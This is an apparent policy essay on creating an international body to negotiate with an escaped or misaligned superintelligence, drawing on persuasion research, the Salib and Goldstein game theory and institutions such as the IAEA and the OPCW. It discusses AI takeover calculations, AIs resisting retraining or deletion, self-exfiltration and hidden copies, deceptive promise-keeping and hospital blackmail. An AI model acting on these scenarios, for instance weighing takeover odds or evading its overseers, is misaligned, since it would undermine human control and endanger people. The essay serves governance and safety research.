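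But the limits only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, who still moved people by almost ten points. A minute and a half is also far too short to check the facts. Waiting overnight would give the envoys time to do that and to sleep, but nobody has tested whether it would make them harder to persuade. The delay would also be cruel if patients were waiting for a hospital's records.

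Keeping the exchange in writing would let colleagues read each message before the envoy does and remove links and attachments. Writing alone would not protect the envoys, since the AI in these experiments won by writing. Because participants were so bad at spotting false claims, separate fact-checkers should also examine each message, ideally people who never see the system's argument as a whole.

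The envoys who talk to the system should not also decide how to respond to it. Police negotiators often work this way, and it gives them an honest reason for not agreeing to anything on the spot. The system would then have to persuade officials it had no direct contact with. It could still influence them through the envoy's report, because an envoy who believes what the system says will sincerely recommend what it wants. The officials should therefore also get an assessment from someone who has seen only the verified facts.

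Sending everyone the full transcript would be self-defeating, because the arguments could persuade readers too. The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of the transcripts from Hackenburg's experiments private, partly because developers could use them to train more persuasive AI. A superintelligence's most successful conversations would be even more dangerous to share. Governments that follow the conversation should therefore appoint a few monitors instead of circulating the transcript among ministers.

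Rotating the envoys would limit how long the system could spend influencing any one person. But the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured took months to fade, so a day off might not undo much, and they don't know whether repeated conversations strengthen it. Rotation also gives the system new people to try to persuade and deprives the human side of experience. It might be better to have a small team work short shifts and to let a colleague who has not been talking to the system remove an envoy at any time.

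Researchers could test most of these safeguards now. They could give hostage negotiators a secret instruction, pay them to keep to it, and have today's best models spend a week trying to persuade them to break it. Some negotiators would work alone, while others would have fact-checkers, delays or a separate decision-maker. The results wouldn't settle whether the safeguards would work against a superintelligence, but any that failed against current AI would not be worth keeping.

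### A system that ignores the channel

These rules bind only people. A system in a sealed data centre can communicate only through the connection its operators provide. But a superintelligence that escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, could hire a programmer, flatter a billionaire or email every parliament in the world, all while pretending to be human. Identity checks on online platforms may keep a persuasive AI away from some of its targets, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, but it could still reach many others.

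When the developer controls everything the system sees, the channel is most exclusive, but the system has the least reason to believe what it hears. A system outside the developer's control could confirm that the envoys are genuine by looking up the body's published key on many independent websites, but it could also talk to someone else.

The system might still choose the body's channel if the body offered something nobody else could. *Making deals with early schemers* argues that AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal, while weaker ones that conspire against people may lack good alternatives to one. A private accomplice could rent a weaker system a server but couldn't stop the police from seizing it, whereas a body backed by the relevant governments perhaps could.

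Humans may not keep to a single channel. The Indian Express reports that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement in September 2026 asking UN members to explore a new international institution for AI, but that the United States, China and India did not sign. If those three also stayed outside an agreement on contact, a system could approach each of them separately. Governments that joined could punish companies and officials for replying without permission, but this would not deter someone who mistook the system for a human stranger and thought he was helping.

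The body would therefore have to make its channel easy to find and worth using. It could publish its address and key in many languages long before they were needed. It could also acknowledge every credible message within minutes, even if a considered answer took until the next day, because a system that heard nothing for a day could write to someone else.

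## What the body could offer, and whether a bargain would hold

A superintelligence has little reason to use the contact body's channel unless the body can give it something. The body might offer computers to run on, money, or a promise that nobody will delete it. In return, the body might ask where the system has hidden its copies, how it broke into a hospital's network, or whether the developer's next model is safe. Even if both sides would gain from the exchange, it could fail because each would have to trust the other to deliver.

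### Why enemies bargain, and why they sometimes fight

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, applies the theory of war to conflict between humans and AIs. Suppose the two sides fight over the world's resources. The war destroys 20% of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40%. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%, which leaves 20% to bargain over.

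The bargain fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each gives itself a 70% chance, each expects to get 56% of the total by fighting, and no split can give both that much. This mistake is more likely if the developer overrates its off switch or the AI hides its abilities. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein oppose a broad right to privacy for AIs.

A shifting balance of power can also prevent a deal. If people expect an AI to be far stronger next year, they have a reason to destroy it now, and the AI has a reason to expect the attack. Salib and Goldstein mention the Peloponnesian War as a possible historical example. The danger would be greater with an AI that could improve within weeks.

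### Why both sides attack

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to retrain it or replace it with a more obedient model. The AI then has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. The government would probably help the company, so the AI also has a reason to disempower people in general.

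Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Attacks are all-out, because an enemy that survives might strike back. These are the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's draft of the article:

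| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides end up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000 by ignoring the other.

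Only the order of the numbers matters. That order rests on the assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They also limit the argument to AIs of "moderate power", which can evade human control but would risk a lot by fighting. People can switch off anything weaker, and an AI that could win with almost no losses has no need to negotiate. A contact body would also be most useful for dealing with AIs in this range.

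### Why a promise not to delete the AI may fail

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a promise not to delete an AI would prevent conflict by itself, though it is the obvious thing for an AI that fears deletion to ask for. People could still make the AI work for them all day, so the promise would protect it only from the worst outcome.

In the example, the promise raises the payoff of an AI that obeys from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the payoff of humans who exploit it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then gets more from obeying (1,500) than from fighting (1,000), and humans still get more from exploiting it (3,500) than from leaving it alone (3,000), so the outcome is peaceful but unequal.

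But this depends heavily on the numbers. If the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would do better by attacking. No promise of this kind can work then, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The promise is also hard to believe, because the people who have to keep it would lose whatever it gives the AI.

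### How trade could change the result

A peace treaty would not solve the problem either. Whichever side broke it would escape punishment by winning, because there would be either no court left to punish the AI or no AI left to sue the humans.

Salib and Goldstein propose many small trades instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, which it could use as it liked. Without enforceable contracts, even this trade is a small prisoner's dilemma, since each side would like to receive the goods without giving anything back. If a court can penalize cheating, both sides do better by delivering. The AI would therefore need the right to make contracts, own what it earned and sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

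In the draft, each side gains 3 from every completed trade. An attack could win 5,000 but would end all trade. If trade continues, each side will have earned more after 1,667 trades than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people or AIs may place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is too optimistic. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the whole series is worth only 3,000 on average, even with no limit on the number of trades, so attacking for 5,000 looks better. With these payoffs, the chance of a breakdown would have to be below 0.06% per trade for trading to be worth more than attacking. People and an AI that had just discovered each other could hardly be so confident.

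With larger exchanges, worth 30 each, trade could survive a risk of breakdown ten times as high. A contact body should therefore look for exchanges that matter to both sides, even if it begins with small ones to test the other side's good faith.

Trade doesn't remove the danger of war, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. But making trade more valuable can make up for some lack of trust. With the draft's payoffs, if peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%.

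The historical evidence is encouraging, but it comes entirely from humans, who can't copy themselves or double their abilities in a month as a superintelligence might. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that countries with strong economic ties are less likely to fight. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

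The contact body could not grant AIs legal rights, but it could break a large bargain into small exchanges. It might offer an escaped system one more day of running time for the location of one hidden copy, and then make the next offer. If either side cheated, the other would lose only one day or one copy.

### When a deal beats a takeover

Whether an AI should prefer a deal to attempting a takeover depends partly on how much it trusts people to honour the deal. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and a deal at d if people honour it and 0 if they don't. If a takeover would succeed with probability s, and the AI thinks people will honour the deal with probability c, it should prefer the deal if c × d is greater than s.

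Suppose an AI values a deal as much as a 20% chance of taking over. If it thinks people are 50% likely to keep their word, it should accept only if its chance of a successful takeover is below 10%. If a trusted contact body raises its confidence to 90%, that limit rises to 18%. Even complete trust would raise the limit only to 20%, so a trusted body helps only if a takeover is unlikely to succeed.

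If an AI had a 30% chance of taking over and were 90% confident that the body would honor a deal, people would have to offer it more than a third of what a successful takeover would be worth to it. Anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower governments easily, as most advocates of a ban do, will think that no acceptable offer would be large enough.

The value of the deal to the AI depends on what it wants. A year in one data centre might give it nearly everything if it wants to finish a particular mathematical proof, but very little, compared with using all the computers on Earth, if it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. The envoys should therefore try to learn the system's aims before proposing a deal, though it might lie about them to get a better offer.

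The example also treats a takeover as a choice the AI has to make now. An AI that could wait might accept the deal, take what it was offered and attack later, when its chances were better. Offering computing power is risky because the AI could use it to improve itself before attacking. Salib and Goldstein recognise that, under their own proposal, an AI of moderate power could similarly use its earnings to become too strong to need peace. They would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight.

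Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developer may replace it within months with a model that has different aims. An AI with little chance of ever taking over might reasonably prefer a modest deal now, especially if it would dislike its successor as much as people would.

### Making the body's promises believable

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* also calls for an independent organisation that could start building trust now by brokering deals between AI companies and their own models. The deals are meant for AIs that are misaligned and very capable but can't yet take over on their own. These AIs would receive a reward for admitting their misalignment and helping to make later models safe.

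The organisation would never lie to AIs. It would make small deals with them, keep those deals publicly, and hold money in escrow until the agreed conditions were met. It would find ways to make the deals binding under current law and let AIs spend their money or computing power with some freedom, under safeguards. An AI that feared punishment for reporting its company or another AI could turn to the organisation for protection. The organisation could also set aside funds for AIs that could have attempted a takeover but did not.

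This organisation would mostly work with models on their developers' servers, before any emergency. A contact body could do the same, which would give its staff practice and give a future superintelligence a track record to check.

Escrow makes a developer's promise easier to believe because once the developer has handed ten million dollars to trustees, it can't save the money by breaking its word. But a government could still seize the fund. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Edward I, who expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them fell due. Keeping the assets in several countries would make it harder for any one government to take them all.

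A record of kept promises is useful but limited evidence that the body would keep a larger one, because a swindler also keeps small promises until the prize is large enough. Paying a model a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time, as agreed, doesn't prove that the body would keep a dangerous system running for ten years. The record would be more convincing if it included promises that had become expensive or unpopular to keep. A body that expects to deal with many AIs also has more to lose by cheating one of them.

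A developer that would rather sell a newer model has a reason to delete the old one. An independent body wouldn't have this conflict of interest, but it also wouldn't control the developer's machines, and its honesty would do little good if the government could cancel its agreements. If the AI thinks the body is 95% likely to keep its promises and the government is 60% likely to let it, the AI should be only 57% confident that the deal will hold.

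Each possible payment has its own weaknesses.

| Offer | Who could break the promise | How the system could check | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money held by trustees | The trustees, or a government that seizes the fund | Public accounts and independent auditors | The system could buy servers or human help |
| Running time | The data centre's owner or its government | Directly, while it is running | The system could improve or copy itself |
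| Safe storage of its weights | Whoever holds the copies | Hardly at all, since a deleted system notices nothing | Thieves could steal and restart it |
| A law against deleting it | Legislators | Published laws and court rulings | People might be unable to stop it later |

Storage is probably the safest first offer, because a stored system can't do anything. It is also the hardest offer for the system to verify. The body could place encrypted copies with institutions in several countries and have each publish regular proof that its copy was intact, but the system would still have to trust those institutions after it stopped running.

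Forethought also suggests testing when deliberately misaligned models will admit their misalignment in return for a reward. Researchers could give a model a hidden aim, promise it something that serves that aim, and see whether it confesses, and whether it does so more often after seeing evidence of kept promises. A model with a planted aim might behave quite differently from one that developed its own, but an offer that failed even with the planted aim would be a poor basis for an emergency plan.

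### Whether people could trust the AI

AI can already deceive a partner. Salib and Goldstein cite CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy better than the average skilled human, partly by persuading people to ally with it and then breaking the alliance. Because the game rewards treachery, this shows that an AI can make false promises skilfully, not that it will do so in every setting.

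Threatening to punish the AI may not work. Kolt considers penalties such as confiscating an AI's assets, banning it from certain activities, modifying it or destroying it. Developers may be reluctant to build such penalties into a profitable product, and people may be unable to impose them on an AI more capable than they are. Even if they could, penalties that deter a person or a company might not deter the AI.

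It would be safer if the AI kept agreements because it considered them binding. Kolt draws here on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat the rules as standards for their own conduct and other people's. Developers might be able to train this attitude into an AI. But it would be very hard to distinguish an AI that respects its promises from one that has learned to appear to, particularly since AIs often find shortcuts to a good test score.

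An AI might also keep to the wording of an agreement while defeating its purpose. Suppose it promised to reveal every copy of itself. It could secretly train a new model with the same aims, then hand over all its copies and truthfully say that none remained. A superintelligence would be better than the body's lawyers at finding such gaps, so the envoys should state the purpose of each term and reserve the right to stop providing what the body had promised if the AI defeated that purpose.

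The body should also prefer promises that people can check. Engineers can test whether a security flaw exists, and investigators can visit a server where the AI says it has hidden a copy, but nobody can confirm that there are no other copies. A promise never to attack is even less useful, because people learn that it was false only when the attack comes. Some results are dangerous even though they look easy to check. A new medicine, for example, might pass every trial and still have a harmful effect that the AI designed to appear years later.

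Paying in instalments gives the AI a reason to behave only while more payments are due. If both sides know which payment is the last, the AI may cheat after receiving it, and people who foresee this may cheat first. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore requires trade with no fixed last round. The body could offer renewable terms, with a new payment each month for as long as inspectors find no breach.

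Penalties for a breach should reflect how much power the breach gives the AI. An AI that copies itself onto one unauthorised server might hurt nobody, but this could be its first step beyond human control. Salib and Goldstein would punish such acts severely even when no damage results. The contact body could do the same by ending all payments after one secret copy, while treating a late report as a minor fault.

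### Whether an AI can make a binding agreement

The contracts Salib and Goldstein have in mind would require a change in the law, because today's AI agents lack legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to make legal agreements. They also can't sue. Kolt notes that an AI could get around this by asking a person to act for it, and that several websites already let AI agents hire humans.

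Governments could give AIs legal personality. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that the law already treats companies, some Indian temples and a river in New Zealand as persons. He thinks most legal systems could add AI to the list, but that none has to and none should at present. He regards Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia as a publicity stunt.

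Chesterman mainly worries that developers would use legal personhood for AI to avoid responsibility. After a fatal crash, a carmaker could argue that the self-driving car itself owed the damages, even if the car owned nothing and could not pay. Companies are legal persons too, but people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to humans, whereas even an AI's makers may not understand why it acted.

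Salib and Goldstein partly answer this worry by proposing that AIs be allowed to own property, so that an AI could pay damages and would have something to lose. But a developer might shift all of the liability to an AI that owns almost nothing. A government that recognised AIs as persons would therefore need to require them to hold enough assets or insurance to cover likely harm, and to keep developers liable for their own negligence.

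The two sides also disagree about timing, mainly because they want legal personality for different purposes. Salib and Goldstein want it as a safety measure, so they would grant the basic rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit, and would rather be early than late. Granting rights before AIs become dangerous is better evidence of peaceful intentions, because people give something up by doing so. Chesterman would keep AIs as property for now and reconsider if one showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

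A dangerous system wouldn't need to be conscious to be party to a bargain. Companies have no feelings, but people sign contracts with them because courts can enforce the terms. But Chesterman's worry about developers applies now, while the benefits of AI rights depend on systems that nobody has built. A government could limit the danger by recognising an AI only as a party to an agreement with the contact body, and not for ordinary business.

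One of several more cautious options Chesterman describes is to let AIs act for humans in limited areas such as trading, but never in their own name. Laws on electronic transactions already allow software to conclude contracts for people, and treat its mistakes as those of the person using it. This works for an AI that orders office supplies, but not for a superintelligence that isn't acting for any human.

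Another of his options is an international charter to stop countries from granting or denying AIs recognition in ways that unsettle the law elsewhere. If governments were competing for a system's cooperation during first contact, legal personality would be an easy and attractive offer, and the system could choose the country with the weakest conditions.

Until governments change the law, people could make a binding agreement among themselves for the AI's benefit. The developer might promise the contact body that it would preserve the model for ten years, and the government might promise not to interfere. If either broke its promise, the contact body could sue, provided it had legal personality. A court could also appoint a human guardian to speak for the AI, much as human guardians speak for the Whanganui River in New Zealand.

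Such an agreement would legally bind the people but not the AI. Binding the AI too might add little, because a court order against an escaped superintelligence might be unenforceable. Chesterman observes that licences, liability and penalties all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. Holding the AI to its side of the bargain would instead require inspections and carrying out the exchange in stages.

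### A superintelligence that needs nothing from people

A bargain requires people to have something the AI wants. A system better than people at every task might have no reason to trade with them.

Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, even though Alice would finish the return sooner, because she can earn more in that half hour than Betty charges.

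In the same way, an AI devoted to finding prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers. Robots could do the work better, but controlling them would take computing power away from the search. People don't need advanced AI chips to live, so the AI could save chips by employing people. The argument would fail if the AI were short of energy rather than chips, because people need energy too and the AI would use it more efficiently. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

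Comparative advantage also offers less protection than the example suggests. Alice gains more by hiring Betty than by doing the work herself, but she might gain even more by robbing Betty. An AI that could force people to work, or replace them cheaply, would have little reason to pay them. The theory also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If the land that feeds a technician would be worth more to the AI as a site for solar panels, paying her enough to live on may cost more than her work is worth.

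So the argument for trade still depends on making conquest less attractive to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works at least some of the time, or a "dead hand" that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, so that it couldn't count on capturing the world's chip factories intact. But a false alarm or a hacker might set off the dead hand, and an AI that learned of it might try to disable it first.

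Salib and Goldstein concede that nothing they propose would help against an AI strong enough to win without significant losses. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to defeat humans before they could destroy the resources it wanted. This is plausible for an AI that depends on a few chip factories, but less reassuring if the AI can build its own factories or persuade people not to use their defences.

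### Rewarding threats

Bargaining could also encourage AIs to make threats. If a system locked a hospital's records, demanded a data centre and got one, later AIs could read about it and conclude that attacking hospitals works. A concession that saved lives in the short term might therefore put more lives at risk later.

The contact body could reduce this danger by rewarding cooperation and refusing to reward a system for stopping harm it was causing. It would make a good offer to a system that came forward before hurting anyone, and a much worse one or none to a system that began with an attack. Forethought's proposed fund for AIs that never attempted a takeover follows the same principle.

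Whether this works depends on how often governments give in to blackmail. Suppose, in the units of the earlier example, that coming forward is worth 0.2 to an AI, successful blackmail is worth 0.3, and failed blackmail is worth nothing. If governments give in half the time, blackmail is worth 0.15 on average, so the AI does better by coming forward. If they give in four times out of five, blackmail is worth 0.24, and the AI does better by attacking the hospital.

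The refusal will be hardest to maintain when it matters most. A minister who watches patients die may give in despite the policy, and a superintelligence could predict that she will. The body could announce in advance that it would agree to short, practical truces under threat, such as a day's pause in the search for copies while doctors recover the records, but would never grant lasting rewards. The envoys could then save some lives without lying. If the body instead made a false promise and broke it once the patients were safe, the next system would have good reason not to believe it.

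Salib and Goldstein note that an offer from someone who is free to destroy the AI looks more like a threat than a bargain. A system that signs only to escape deletion has little reason to keep the agreement once it is out of danger. People can't give up the power to shut down a dangerous system, but they could promise to store its weights even if the talks fail. A system that believed the promise would have less to lose by refusing a bad offer or by telling the truth.

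## CERN, the IAEA, the Red Cross and other institutions as models

A contact body would need a steady income, a right to enter other people's data centres, and some defence against governments that wanted to break its promises if it were to keep even a modest promise to an AI, such as storing its weights for ten years. No organisation has all three for AI, but several older ones have some of them for work on physics, nuclear material, chemical weapons or prisoners of war. Most proposals for governing AI internationally borrow from at least one of these organisations.

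### CERN and the projects named after it

In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that created CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. By 2025 it had 25 member states. Each has one vote in the council and pays dues based on its national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of a yearly budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. Because members owe their dues under a treaty, CERN can plan far ahead. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008.

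A contact body would need an income as steady as CERN's, but CERN's openness would be less useful as a model. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a contact body would have to withhold some of what it learned. CERN's agreements with its host states would be more useful to copy. Swiss and French officials cannot enter CERN's premises without the director-general's consent, and the same protection could keep a contact body's host government from obtaining its records.

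The politics of CERN's members still affect its work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the council suspended Russia's observer status, and in November 2024 it let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire, which cut off several hundred scientists at Russian institutes. Physics research could continue without them, but a contact body that expelled a state for invading its neighbour might later discover that a superintelligence was running in that state's data centre.

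Most people who invoke CERN want to build advanced AI together rather than communicate with it. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first secure its chips and data centres against theft, then agree on a safety plan. Only then would it build AI well beyond human level and share smaller versions with the world. If the project were far ahead of its rivals, it could slow down when it needed to. Brundage admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", mainly because nobody has written a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and governments.

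*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) supplies much of the missing detail for Europe. The proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, several times what CERN spends. Its first members would be EU countries, neighbouring states, and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada, and their governments would keep ultimate control. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside research, as at the American agency ARPA, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tight security. Tiered membership would protect sensitive technology but make the institution less open than CERN.

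The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a CERN for AI in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission compared its planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for European companies and researchers, to CERN. These would supply computing power but not form a joint laboratory. Nothing on the blueprint's scale appears to exist yet.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners ran communications satellites from the 1960s. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members' votes would depend on how much they invested. The United States would have 52% and could decide most questions alone, while eight other founders, including Britain, Japan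 and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Major decisions, such as whether to release an AI model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Forethought adds two safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, with six of the nine needed to unlock them. A contact body could divide an AI's weights in the same way to make its promise to store the AI more believable. If any six parts were enough to restore the AI, it could survive even if three governments destroyed theirs.

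The kill switches would instead weaken a promise of running time if each government could use its switch alone. If each of the nine governments independently had a 95% chance of leaving its switch untouched for the length of a deal, the chance that all nine would do so would be about 63%. Requiring several governments to act together would strengthen the promise but slow an emergency shutdown.

Forethought published the plan as work in progress, and its author does not intend to pursue it further. It has the same problem as both versions of CERN for AI. An organisation that had spent €30 billion on a system would be as reluctant as any company to admit losing control of it, so the envoys would have to come from outside that organisation.

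### Nuclear inspectors and the attack on Iran

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna took effect in 1957. The agency now has about 180 member states and a yearly budget of more than €400 million, and it does not build reactors or bombs itself. A board of 35 states runs it between annual conferences. The statute gives some of these seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for an AI agency would secure board seats for the United States and China.

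IAEA inspectors compare a state's declaration of its nuclear material with what they find, using cameras, seals and samples. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them before 1991, so the agency later drew up a stronger agreement called the additional protocol. In states that have accepted it, inspectors can ask to see other places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. When a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board calls on it to comply and reports it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

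Events in Iran in 2025 showed how little protects the IAEA's inspection system from force. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation and the inspectors left, unable to account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency's director general could do little except report on the attacks. Grossi (2025) recalls in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that he did so in detail to both the board and the Security Council.

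A contact body could find itself in the same position. Suppose its inspectors confirm that a system in one country's data centre is making demands, and a rival country bombs the building while the envoys are still asking what the system wants. Any copies elsewhere would conclude that talking to the body had led the attackers to the system. The body could reduce this danger by withholding the location from governments that did not need it, but it could hardly do so if it had to report to the Security Council.

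The agency has done better as a go-between. World Nuclear News' *Argentina nominates Grossi for UN Secretary General role* describes Grossi's mediation over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The plant is on the front line and has been under Russian military control since March 2022. Agency staff have lived there since September 2022. When the plant lost outside power for a month in the autumn of 2025, the agency got both armies to accept local ceasefires so that engineers could repair the power lines. Neither side wanted a meltdown, and the agency's experts were already at the plant. A contact body should study this part of the agency's work most closely, because the ceasefires were short, practical and easy to check.

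Grossi told Dialogue Earth that his work had allowed him to establish dialogue with Presidents Putin and Zelensky, Iran and Israel. But he was also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. According to The Algemeiner's *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025), Iran's ambassador accused him of deliberately failing to condemn the attacks and called him unfit for the post. Fair or not, the charge was easy to make because one of the attackers could have vetoed his candidacy. A contact body could avoid this problem by barring its head from seeking another international post for several years.

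### The call for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in a post that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict what developers could deploy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month, but states have not created such an agency.

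OpenAI has since turned to common standards for developers. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful models, and someone would still have to check that proof. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

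Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an agency to oversee frontier AI and called for compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Its author, who once represented the OECD in G20 negotiations, complains that the Security Council ignored the plan at its September session. She argues that governments can create institutions quickly in a crisis, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That agency took about a year to set up after the 1973 oil embargo, which is fast by diplomatic standards but far too slow for first contact.

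In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. The comparison with nuclear material partly supports him, since a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. But large numbers of advanced chips are difficult to hide. A contact body would also have an easier task than an arms inspector while a system remained in one known data centre, because it would need to enter only that building. If the system escaped, Kozyulin's objection would apply in full.

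### A power that no state has used

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a stronger right of entry on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The state may cover up equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

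No state is known to have demanded such an inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused to demand an inspection in return. The timetable would also need to be shorter for AI. Up to five days can pass between notice and entry. That may be tolerable when the evidence is a factory full of chemicals, but an AI's weights can leave a building over the internet in much less time.

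The OPCW's best-known success was in Syria. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors were in the country within six weeks of the attack, and by the following summer ships had carried away the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. But the declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. An AI that gave inspectors a list of its copies could also leave some out, and these would be harder to find than chemical weapons because they take up much less space.

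Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW during the Syrian operation, now campaigns on AI. He and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argue that people have governed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). The Syrian case supports their argument, though it also suggests that states may let inspectors in only under severe threat.

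*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a detailed plan that borrows from both inspectorates. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The Security Council's five permanent members would each have a seat on a 15-member council, but no veto. Large groups of AI chips would have to be in declared facilities, perhaps ones that inspectors could reach from an international airport within 12 hours.

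The drafters would require a majority of the council to approve a challenge inspection, which means eight votes with every member present. This reverses the OPCW's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of its council vote to stop it. If most governments hesitate and abstain, the OPCW's inspectors can go ahead, but the new agency's could not. A contact body should follow the OPCW's voting rule and also let its own director order the inspection, so that no state has to accuse another.

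The draft handles emergencies better, because it lets the agency's director-general tighten certain technical limits at once when delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A contact body's director could have a similar power to grant a system one more day of running time, with the council deciding on anything longer. The drafters stress that they are not experts in international law and offer the text only as an illustration. Their agency would have no envoys, because its purpose is to prevent a superintelligence from emerging.

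### The Red Cross and its confidential visits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gets into prisons and war zones mainly by persuading armies and armed groups that it will not take sides or make public what it sees, whereas inspectors come to check whether someone is breaking the rules. Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863, a year before states adopted the first Geneva Convention. Private founders of a contact body could take some encouragement from that order of events.

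The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law. Its governing assembly consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves, and no government has a vote. Yet the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to speak to them without witnesses. Governments provide most of its money voluntarily and can stop doing so. In November 2025 the ICRC announced that it would cut its 2026 budget by 17%, to 1.8 billion Swiss francs, and eliminate about 2,900 jobs.

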